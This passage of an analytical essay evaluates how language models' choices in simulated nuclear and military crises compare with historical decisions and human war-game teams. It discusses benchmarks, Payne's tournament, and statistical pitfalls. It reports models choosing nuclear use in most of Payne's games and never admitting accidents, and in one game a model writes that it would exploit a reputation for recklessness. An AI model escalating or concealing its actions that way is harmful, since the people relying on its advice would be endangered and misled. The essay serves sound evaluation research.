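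In this invented example, a researcher takes 20 decision points with four options each and runs a model 100 times on each. Before starting, the researcher also picks a simple rule to compare with the model, which is to continue the present policy for another day. Within a row, the model does equally well at every decision point, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Decision points | Share of runs in which the model makes the historical choice | Decision points at which the simple rule gives the historical choice |
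|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 8 |
| 7 | 60% | 4 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 |
| All 20 | 59.5% | 12, or 60% |

The model scores well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but a rule that ignores the crisis does just as well, as the last column shows. The model also fails on the five occasions when leaders markedly changed policy, which are probably the ones that matter most.

The margin of error depends on what the researcher counts as one observation. Treating all 2,000 runs as independent gives a 95% range of about 57% to 62%. This is far too narrow, because the 100 runs at each decision point repeat the same question. The right calculation uses the 20 percentages, one for each decision point.

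1. Find the standard deviation of the 20 percentages, which is 32 points.
2. Divide by the square root of 20 to get a standard error of 7.2 points.
3. Multiply by 2.09, the usual value for 20 observations, to get a margin of 15 points either way.

The range is then about 44% to 75%. Running the model 1,000 times at each decision point instead of 100 would narrow it by less than 1%, so the researcher needs more decision points to narrow it much further. The current 20 may not be fully independent if several come from the same crisis.

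Scoring by the average also rewards overconfidence. If leaders in a certain position would choose a blockade six times in ten and an air strike otherwise, a model that splits its runs the same way gives an average probability of 52% to whatever the leaders do. A model that always chooses the blockade gets 60%, although it describes the leaders less accurately. The Brier score, where lower is better, corrects this by giving the first model an average of 0.24 and the second 0.40. A study should report both the average and the Brier score, since the average is easier to understand.

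Jansen and Pehlke's missile crisis game has one reference history and many model runs. The four moves in the reference history were labelled escalating, signalling, de-escalating and de-escalating. The 43 full-length runs matched it on 58% of moves, well above the 25% expected from random labels. But a rule of "always de-escalate" would match 50%, and "escalate once, then de-escalate" would match 75%. The second rule relies on hindsight, so it would be an unfair baseline for a leader, but it is fair for a model that has read how the crisis ended. The overall label matched history in 56 of the 60 runs, but "always de-escalate" would have matched in all 60.

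*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland with the International Crisis Behavior project's data on territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Using many disputes gives a range of human behaviour instead of the choice made in a single case, but the disputes differed from one another and from the simulation.

### A record without nuclear war

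No government has used nuclear weapons in a crisis since 1945, so the human baseline for nuclear use is zero, but zero uses in a small number of crises is weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose a researcher has records of 20 independent crises, each with the same probability *p* of ending in nuclear use. The probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so at 95% confidence the records are compatible with a risk of up to 14% in each crisis. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 crises without nuclear use.

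The limit matters because models rarely choose nuclear use either. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, every model chose it in under 2% of its escalation answers. Leaders with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each crisis would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting through 20 crises without using them. An archive of 20 crises therefore can't show whether leaders are more or less likely than such a model to use nuclear weapons.

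Real crises are not independent, which makes the problem worse. Kennedy and Khrushchev confronted each other over Berlin in 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, and later leaders studied the Cuban crisis. If 20 related crises contain only as much information as five independent ones, the upper limit rises from 14% to 45%. The danger also varied between crises, so the average risk could be low even if one crisis was very dangerous.

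The survival of archives also biases the sample. A general nuclear war could have destroyed the records and killed the historians who would have read them, so historians can study only crises that ended without such a war, whether the risk was small or large. The calculation above ignores this bias, so the true limit could be higher than 14%. The bias is weaker for a limited nuclear strike because many records would survive, as American records of the 1945 bombings did.

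Researchers can learn more by comparing steps short of nuclear use that did occur, such as alerts, ultimatums and recommendations to bomb. The tapes often include the arguments for and against these steps.

### Asking the same question many times

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is the best available guide to repeated testing, although it has no human answers. Jensen and colleagues turned their 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences. Each of the eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time. The researchers calculated the share of each answer within a scenario, then gave every scenario equal weight. They estimated margins of error by resampling scenarios rather than single responses, following the same principle as the example with 20 decision points.

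In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Most of these choices were threats. All five runs agreed on an average of 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a single run could give a very misleading impression of a model. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

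It is hard to judge whether agreement on 43% of prompts is low, because nobody has put the same questions to people five times. Kennedy seemed to accept a reprisal for the lost U-2 on the afternoon of 27 October, but had decided against one by the evening. Experts who answered the scenarios twice, some weeks apart, would provide a useful comparison. Jensen's team wants future researchers to collect expert answers and measure how much the experts agree.

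*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's summary of the benchmark it built with a Washington think tank, recommends reporting results for each scenario as well as overall averages. An archival study should likewise report results for each decision point, so that readers can see whether a model matched Kennedy on the blockade or only on routine decisions to wait.

### Changes of wording and language

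Older models were inconsistent even when they didn't have to choose from a list of actions. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to advise a president during a confrontation over Taiwan. They collected 20 replies at a time and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. They set 0.25 as a cautious threshold for a real difference, and all five models exceeded it.

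Two replies from GPT-4 scored 0.73. One advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The other advised spending $200 million on faster delivery of automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

The researchers also turned off randomness in word choice for most of the models and gave each model 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The replies varied less than before but still differed in substance. Today's models may be more consistent, but the experiment shows that turning off randomness does not remove the variation caused by wording. A researcher should write several versions of each briefing packet and count the variation in replies across versions as part of the margin of error.

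The language of a prompt can have a much larger effect. Touchent ran the nuclear contest in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, and four of those five launched nearly every time in any language.

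Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using the situation in which Claude Sonnet was already winning. With the prompt in English, telling the model to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. When it was told to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. The standard prompt already asked for the model's reasoning, so the rise to 93% came from the added instruction about how to think and write, not from asking for reasons. A study that compares written reasons with a transcript should therefore word its request for reasons the same way in every run, and test whether other wordings change the choices.

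In the English runs where Claude Sonnet was winning, it launched far less often when its answer used moral terms such as "civilians" or "genocide" (1 of 13 answers) than when it did not (11 of 17). The moral language may have influenced the decision, or the model may have chosen restraint first and then justified it. Touchent also chose the list of terms after reading the answers, which could have exaggerated the link.

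English is the obvious language for a comparison with ExComm. The choice is harder for the Soviet Presidium notes or Saddam Hussein's tapes, because a model might give different advice in Russian or Arabic than in English. Touchent tested neither language, so a researcher using those records should run the model in both the original language and English and report the results separately.

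## What comparisons with living players have found

A real crisis happens only once, but researchers can repeat a war game with as many teams as they can recruit. At least three published studies have each had people and models play the same game, always with an invented crisis.

### Experts and models in a Taiwan crisis

The largest study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared three OpenAI models with human players in a fictional confrontation near Taiwan in 2026. The players were 214 people from government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, who formed 48 teams. An earlier conference version had 107 experts in 21 teams and only two of the models.

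Each team played officials advising the American president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats had crowded a US carrier group and shot at one of its helicopters. The president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. In the first move, teams recommended when the ships could fire and whether to use a new AI defence system that could choose targets and fire by itself. In the second move, teams chose a response after the system had killed Chinese militiamen. The president had set it to automatic regardless of their earlier advice. Teams could select as many actions as they liked from lists with 21 in total.

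The researchers also varied three details at random: the system's accuracy (70–85% or 95–99%), the crew's training, and whether China reacted by claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan or kept to the status quo. Only China's reaction changed the experts' choices, and it changed all three models' choices too. The crew's training also changed GPT-3.5's choices. In the earlier version, the system's accuracy had affected both models instead, so these smaller effects are not very reliable.

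A single model played all the members of a team. It read descriptions of six players, wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words among them for each move, and then selected the team's actions. Each model played 80 games.

| Model | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Favoured more than by the experts, first move | Favoured more than by the experts, second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | Holding fire unless fired upon | Raising arms production; calling up reserves or a draft |
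| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | Holding fire unless fired upon; AI targeting with a human firing | Raising arms production; domestic intelligence |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | Holding fire unless fired upon; AI targeting with a human firing | Raising arms production; special operations |

"About as often" here means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a loose standard with 48 teams. If half the experts chose an action, a model's rate would have to differ from theirs by roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The models and experts may therefore have differed on some of the actions counted as matches.

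The count also gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it fired at Chinese vessels in about 23 more games in every 100 than the other two models did. An evaluator would care much more about that difference than about its choices on economic incentives.

Jensen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that models "can be" more aggressive than experts. That summary is fair only with the word "can", because the models were not consistently more aggressive. In the first move, GPT-4 and GPT-4o favoured letting the AI system pick targets more than the experts did, but they also tended to choose not to shoot first. In the second move, Lamparth and colleagues found no clear pattern.

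Their overall score for aggressiveness also needs careful interpretation, because it counts every second-move action as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives. Even gathering foreign intelligence or choosing "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" counts. The score is therefore more useful for comparing players than for judging any one of them. Among teams that had made de-escalatory choices in the first move, 65% of the expert teams made aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The uncertainty range for the experts' figure is 50% to 78%, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them.

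#### Orders, discussions and personalities

The researchers also ran the models without the president's three priorities. Including the priorities made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 may have given more weight to protecting lives and ships than to avoiding escalation, which came lower on the list. All the experts received the priorities, so nobody knows whether people would have reacted the same way.

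The models' discussions were poor imitations of a meeting. Each imaginary player usually spoke once, gave a short opinion and agreed with the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. The main exception was a brief debate about the accuracy of the AI system. Researchers who study how groups reach decisions, as Gibson did with ExComm, would learn very little from these scripts.

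Even so, the models were more aggressive when they wrote a discussion than when they simply stated a decision. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but all three models also selected more actions, which moved them further from the experts. A researcher who adjusted the length of the discussion to match the experts on one measure could easily worsen the match on another.

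Changing the players' ages, genders and careers made no significant difference to any model's choices. Neither did describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. If such crude labels have no effect, a subtle biography is unlikely to have much, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to play LeMay in one run and McNamara in the next.

All three models are now old, and the paper predicted that later models would produce better discussions. GPT-4's discussions were already better than GPT-3.5's. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the game with current models, so the paper's findings about discussions and personalities may be out of date.

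### A committee that was bolder than the model

A smaller game based on a similar Taiwan scenario from Stanford had quite different results. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes an exercise at George Mason University in December 2023 in which nine people played a committee of senior American officials. GPT-4 played a second committee with the same roles and received the same news. A team of staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

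The human players were bolder than GPT-4 throughout this game, which doesn't fit Schneider's remark that the AI is always playing LeMay. When Chinese vessels surrounded a disabled American destroyer, the humans authorised lethal force if the navy needed it to reach the ship, while GPT-4 told the navy to act only in defence. When China threatened trade routes, the humans decided to escort merchant ships through the strait, an idea they took from the "tanker war" with Iran in the 1980s. GPT-4 recommended diplomacy, limited sanctions and stronger cyber defences.

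China also responded differently, backing down against the human committee but invading two small Taiwanese islands when it faced GPT-4. The committee had privately decided not to defend those islands, so its firmness elsewhere may have deterred an attack it would not have resisted.

This was one game with one group of people, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge its faults. The China team overheard some of the human committee's discussions, and its members were Americans guessing how Beijing would react. GPT-4 also did not answer some questions, and the organisers did not repeat them because they wanted to keep the game realistic. The result can't show that people are generally bolder than GPT-4, but it does show how misleading a baseline of one committee can be, which is also a problem with using ExComm as a baseline.

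The exercise produced better evidence about generating options. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to answer Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had considered. Afterwards the players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member had raised them. This suggests the extra options had some value, although people may judge good ideas more generously once a game is over.

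### Students and six newer models

Solopova and colleagues tested much newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. Their student groups played two-round crises in the Middle East, the Arctic and the Taiwan Strait, and a one-round exercise about a wildfire in the United States. The agreement rate is the share of decisions on which a model picked exactly the same action as the students.

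| Model | Round one (63 decisions) | Round two (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. Four models did clearly better than that in round one, but none exceeded 33% in round two.

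How the scores compare with random guessing depends on the number of options in each menu. The paper prints one set of menus, for the United States in the first round of the Taiwan crisis, with five economic, six security and five diplomatic options. Guessing would match 19% of choices from menus of that length. If the second-round menus were similar, Gemini and ChatGPT did better than guessing, because a score of 33% on 45 decisions has a margin of error from about 21% to 48%. If most menus had only three or four options, their scores could easily be luck. Mistral's 16% is no better than guessing for any menu length the study used.

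Solopova and her colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the design allows at least two other explanations. The wildfire exercise produced the highest agreement of the four and had no second round, so the second-round average would be lower even if agreement in the other three exercises had stayed the same. The students also heard and discussed the results of round one before choosing again, while the prompt told each model to write its decisions for both rounds in a single reply, so the models chose their second move without knowing the results of the first.

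The same prompt asked each model to decide for every country at once. A student group played one country and had to guess what the others would do, but a model playing both the United States and China did not. A fairer test would use a separate run for each country and give each run the first-round results before asking for further decisions.

#### How often would two student groups agree?

Even 54% is hard to interpret, because the comparison uses only one student choice for each decision. Suppose many groups faced the same three options, and 50% chose the first, 30% the second and 20% the third. Two groups picked at random would agree only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always made the most popular choice would match a random group 50% of the time, and no model could do better on average. Gemini's first-round score might be close to the best possible or well short of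 it. Running each exercise with several student groups would show which.

Exact matching also treats near misses as complete failures. Playing the United States, the students imposed sanctions on Chinese Communist Party members, sent a ship through the Taiwan Strait and proposed a summit. Gemini cut exports of chip technology by 10%, sent the ship and arranged a phone call. It scored one match out of three, the same as if it had sent the ship, halted all chip technology exports and lifted every tariff on Chinese goods.

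#### Severity and arguments

The instructors had graded each option on a six-level scale of severity, from low to extreme. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in round two than in round one. The increase was largest for Mistral and smallest for Qwen. Solopova and her colleagues report that the students also chose more severe actions, but the table of significance tests leaves them out. The paper therefore gives little basis for saying that any model escalated faster than people.

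"Escalated" may not be the right word. In the printed menu, the most severe security option is military action against China, and the most severe diplomatic option is lifting all trade restrictions on Chinese goods. Both are graded "high", although one is an attack and the other a large concession, so the scale seems to measure how big a step is, not how forceful. The rise in severity might also come from the menus. The printed first-round menu has nothing graded "extreme", and if later menus did, random choices would have become more severe too.

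The researchers had GPT-4o label each of the models' explanations with types of argument from a list of 11. People who knew the exercises reviewed some of the labels, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed with GPT-4o. The most common main argument was "strategic stability and de-escalation", at 34% to 38% for every model. Its definition covers deterrence and the balance of power as well as avoiding escalation, so an argument for talks and an argument for a show of force could get the same label.

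The broad de-escalation label makes the main conclusion doubtful. Solopova and her colleagues report that all six models argued in a cooperative style, and they cite the prominence of de-escalation as a reason. But they classify de-escalation as strategic, along with reputation and economic interest, rather than cooperative. They also report the labels only for the models. Students might have used the same polite language, particularly in a class where an instructor was listening.

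Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and fell to 0.39 when the students were added. The drop is small partly because the students account for only 6 of the 21 possible pairs. By a rough calculation, agreement between the students and a typical model would be about 0.34, so the models resembled one another slightly more than they resembled the students.

### Officers facing an artificial Russia

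*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a more recent game that used real officials, though not for the same task. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced ChatGPT playing Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The attachés and a separate group of Russia specialists then judged how realistic the model had been.

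The specialists recognised many of the model's methods. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the incident. But the specialists thought it too logical and measured for the Kremlin. It never made a nuclear threat or tried a direct message between heads of state.

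The instructions could explain much of this. They penalised escalation, and they described the influence of Russia's institutions but not President Putin's temperament or appetite for risk. The game is therefore weak evidence of how the model would have behaved with a fuller profile. The comparison also relied on the specialists' impression of Russian leaders, since no Russian official played the same crisis. Declassified Soviet records could provide firmer evidence of how leaders in Moscow argued, though only for an earlier generation.

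### What living players add to archives

The main advantage of living players is that there can be many of them. The 48 expert teams show a range of behaviour, so a researcher can check whether a model's behaviour falls within it. Organisers can also randomly vary a detail, such as China's posture, to see whether it changes people's choices.

Players can also answer questions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider the post-game discussion essential because it brings out how and why people decided. Jaffer and Jones went further. They surveyed each player before and after the committee talked and asked whether the talk had changed anyone's mind. The ExComm tapes contain no private survey of what each adviser thought before the meeting.

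Players do not face a real crisis. The George Mason game had three turns of about 40 minutes each, and no player had gone several nights without proper sleep or had family living near a target. Kennedy would also have had to answer to Congress, the allies and the voters for his decisions, while a player risks at most some embarrassment in front of colleagues. These differences could affect behaviour in either direction, since players might take more risks with imaginary lives or might not feel the anger that a dead pilot would cause.

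The choice of players also matters. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites the political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 comparisons between members of the public and elites in survey experiments. In over 98% of them, a change to the scenario moved both groups in the same direction, and in almost 90% the size of the effect did not differ. This offers some reassurance to researchers who can recruit only students, but two groups can react equally to a change and still start from different places. If a threat raises support for an air strike from 20% to 30% among officials and from 50% to 60% among students, the effects are identical, but a model that matches the students is far more likely to support the strike than the officials are.

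Nuclear weapons are also an exception, so student players are a poor baseline for decisions about nuclear use, though a reasonable one for sanctions and summits. *Out of the Loop Again* cites several studies that found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions, so its own experiment included 117 British members of parliament. Pauly's comparison of officials with undergraduates suggests a similar gap.

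### Do war games predict real decisions?

No study seems to have directly tested whether people playing a crisis game choose as leaders do in a real crisis. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, believe they don't, and write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias towards action that is contrary to reality. This is plausible, because people who give up a day for a game want something to happen, while a president is often glad if nothing does. But League and Dawson base this judgement on experience and give no measurements.

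The SIGMA games' warning about bombing Vietnam was a forecast of the policy's outcome. It is not evidence that players and presidents make the same choices, and Washington went ahead with the bombing.

Archives could provide the missing test. Researchers could take 20 decision points from little-known crises, build a briefing packet for each, and have 30 teams of former officials play every one. Suppose the teams chose the most forceful option 10% of the time on average. If games predict real behaviour, the leaders should have chosen it in about two of the 20 cases. Six or more would be hard to attribute to chance, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 10% and the cases were independent. It would mean that people show more restraint in games than they do in office.

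A model could be given the same 20 packets. If its choices matched those of the teams but not those of the leaders, it would be a good stand-in for war-game players but a poor guide to how governments act. The existing studies cannot detect that difference because none of them compares a model's choices with decisions that leaders actually made.

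## What simulated nuclear crises show when set beside history

Some of the best-known studies of AI in a crisis had no human players, so readers compare the models with history. No government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945. In Kenneth Payne's 2026 tournament, at least one side crossed his threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards. But his games differed from real crises in many ways besides having models as leaders.

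### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from the 30 options on his escalation ladder. The ladder's hidden scale scored returning forces to their pre-crisis positions at 0, all-out conventional war at 100, a limited nuclear strike at 450 and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities at 1,000. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

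| Share of games reaching each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three cases in all |

King's College London's account of the 95% figure is confusing. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) opens with models "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios, then quotes Payne on tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Payne's paper reports two separate findings, that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games and that at least one side reached level 450 in 95%. The one game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself.

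Payne's "tactical use" category also includes two options above 450 that are threats to destroy cities, with no weapon fired. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those came from three different games and nobody fired later, actual use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. Accidents may also have raised the count, because the rules sometimes moved a nuclear-level action one to three steps up the ladder. Two accidental wars are listed in the table as all-out war, so accidental strikes probably count as use. The share would still be very high after both corrections.

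The rate of nuclear use is much higher per game than per choice. The 21 games contained 658 choices, and Payne's appendix lists 28 at level 450 or above before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11% of choices. The difference between the two rates helps explain why the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark seems to contradict Payne, since Jensen and colleagues found nuclear use in under 2% of every model's escalation answers. Payne's games averaged 31 choices, so if each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly half of all games.

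### Concessions in a game that punished them

The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, whereas both superpowers made concessions in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Payne finds the models' behavior "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

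The contrast looks weaker once the events of 1962 are placed on his ladder. The matches below are rough, and another coder might place the events differently.

| Step in 1962 | Nearest option in Payne's game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance flights over Cuba | Limited military probing | 50 |
| Blockade | No naval option; deploying forces is closest | 40 |
| Soviet missiles leave Cuba | Return to pre-crisis positions, or abandon all forward positions | 0 or −83 |
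| American promise not to invade | Symbolic gesture of restraint | −5 |
| American missiles leave Turkey | Pull back from advanced positions | −53 |
| Each side gives something if the other does | None | None |

If Khrushchev's withdrawal counts as a return to pre-crisis positions, the models made the same move 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices. Payne does not treat a return to pre-crisis positions as a concession because it scores 0.

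The last row matters most because the 1962 crisis ended with a trade, part of it secret, and Payne's menu of moves included no trades. His models could attach a conditional message to a move, but he designed these messages as statements of resolve. The models also had no private channel like the one between Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin.

The rules also discouraged concessions. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding instead of standing still could therefore never gain territory and would often lose it. It might save some troops, but a sensible person trying to win would probably have ignored those eight options too.

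Payne's scenarios pushed the players toward escalation. One warned that allies would defect if the leader backed down. Another stated that the enemy was about to launch and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A third mentioned the nuclear taboo, then added that "all options must be considered". Kennedy heard similar arguments from some of his advisers, but others disagreed. Payne's models received them as part of the scenario description. In one game, Claude did question the warning of an imminent attack, on the ground that the intelligence was shaky, and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

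The models also had nothing to lose, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev could expect a nuclear war to kill millions of their own citizens and perhaps themselves. In the game, using nuclear weapons could bring victory. GPT-5.2, for example, won a contest over mineral deposits with a limited nuclear strike on the final turn.

Every one of Payne's games produced a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which decisive victories were rare. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage, and nuclear strikes were usually limited. Different rules could explain much of this contrast.

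The clearest way to test how much the rules matter would be to have people play Payne's game. If experienced officials also refused every concession, the models' refusals would more likely be due to the game than to the models themselves.

### Deadlines, accidents and signals

GPT-5.2 changed more than the other two models when it faced a deadline. In the open-ended games it lost all four matches against the other models, and its median peak escalation level was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900. Payne concludes that a model can look safely restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another. His data support that, but don't show the deadline alone caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne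 accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

The simulation's deadlines also differed from real ones. When time ran out, the game stopped and whoever held more territory won, so no one could retaliate for a strike on the last turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". ExComm was also under time pressure, because the missile sites were nearing completion and the Joint Chiefs were asking for an air strike on Monday. But Kennedy had to consider how the Soviets would respond to a strike. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and let play continue after the deadline passed.

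The three all-out wars are weaker evidence than they seem because a model deliberately chose only one of them. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a game that began with a warning of an imminent attack. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. In a few footnotes, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing strategic nuclear war, which contradicts his main text.

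The models' behaviour after accidents contrasts more convincingly with history. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible knew that its move had been unintended, could say so publicly without losing territory, and was prompted to consider doing so. None ever did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. According to Deinema and Leydesdorff, it helped in 1962 that each side realised the other's leaders might not have ordered every dangerous incident. The models may have kept quiet because a reputation for recklessness was useful. Gemini wrote in one game that it would exploit such a reputation.

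Payne recorded signals and actions separately, and researchers could apply this part of his design to an archive more easily than any other. He counted a match when the action fell within 50 points of what the model had announced. GPT-5.2 matched 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude was reliable at low levels, but when it acted in the 200 to 500 range, 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. After the loss of the U-2 on 27 October 1962, the Americans did the reverse, threatening to return fire while Kennedy put off doing so. This is closer to the behavior of GPT-5.2, whose actions were on average slightly milder than its signals. One episode doesn't establish a pattern, but coders could compare signals with actions across the whole crisis.

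### Missing fear or a short record

Payne suggests that the models may have treated nuclear weapons so lightly because they feel no fear, one of two possible reasons he gives. He thinks intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded in 1962, and that the taboo on nuclear use may depend partly on gut reactions to images of Hiroshima. This is plausible, but the American officials in Pauly's Cold War games were in no danger either, and they were much more cautious than students. If fear explains their caution, they must have brought that fear into the games with them. Models are trained on the same accounts of Hiroshima, so the explanation works only if such accounts affect models less than they affect people, which nobody has tested in a crisis game.

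His other explanation is that the taboo may be weaker than it looks. The record covers only 80 years, and historians can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war. Under enough pressure, human leaders might also have used nuclear weapons.

But a short record can't explain the gap on its own. Even a record of only five independent crises would be compatible with a risk of at most 45% in each, far below 95%. The explanation works only if Payne's scenarios put more pressure on the players than any real crisis has put on a leader. In that case, the models and the leaders faced different situations, and the difference in their behaviour is not good evidence that models are more warlike.

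### Objectives or training text?

League and Dawson expected escalation in their own game, partly because they had read Payne. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

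League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this can't settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because it assigned no goals and offered no menu. Still, the third version suggests that assigning a goal can be enough to start a nuclear war between models that had otherwise found a way out.

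Panda and Reddie look for an explanation in the training text instead. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, while much less has been written on de-escalating a conventional war, ending a nuclear war after limited use, or accepting defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials are more doubtful in private, but Panda and Reddie think the models probably weren't trained on those discussions. The ExComm transcripts are an exception because they are public.

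Payne suggested that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, may have given GPT-5.2 its restraint, which a deadline could then overcome. Panda and Reddie credit him with nearly the opposite idea, that such training makes models more inclined to escalate. Payne's suggestion fits better with the 2024 war games of Rivera and colleagues, in which the model that escalated most was GPT-4-Base, the only one without that training.

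League and Dawson's first two versions count against a simple form of the training-text argument, because a model trained on a lot of coercive writing should have escalated in those versions too. But the text could still determine what a model does once someone tells it to win. League and Dawson propose several hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario, varying whether it gets a menu and whether it is assigned a goal. These runs would show which feature of the game matters, but they could not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because the training text would be the same in every run.

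To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the training as well. They could give one copy of an open-weight model extra training on the literature of coercion, and give another copy the same amount of training on de-escalation, ending wars and living with defeat. Each copy would then play both with and without an order to win. The table shows the level of escalation each explanation predicts.

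| Source of escalation | Coercion copy, own aims | Coercion copy, told to win | De-escalation copy, own aims | De-escalation copy, told to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Low | High | Low | High |
| Training text | High | High | Low | Low |
| The two in combination | Low | High | Low | Low |

Declassified deliberations would be good training material for the second copy, but researchers could not then test that copy on the crises those records cover. A little extra training might also fail to outweigh everything the model had read before, so finding no difference between the copies would not rule out the training text as a cause. Human teams should play under both sets of instructions too. If an order to win also makes people turn to nuclear weapons, that response is not unique to the models.

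The two pairs of writers also disagree about the purpose of such games. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson accept this, but expect people to make future decisions with AI help, which would make the models' tendencies worth studying in their own right.

### How a few words change the result

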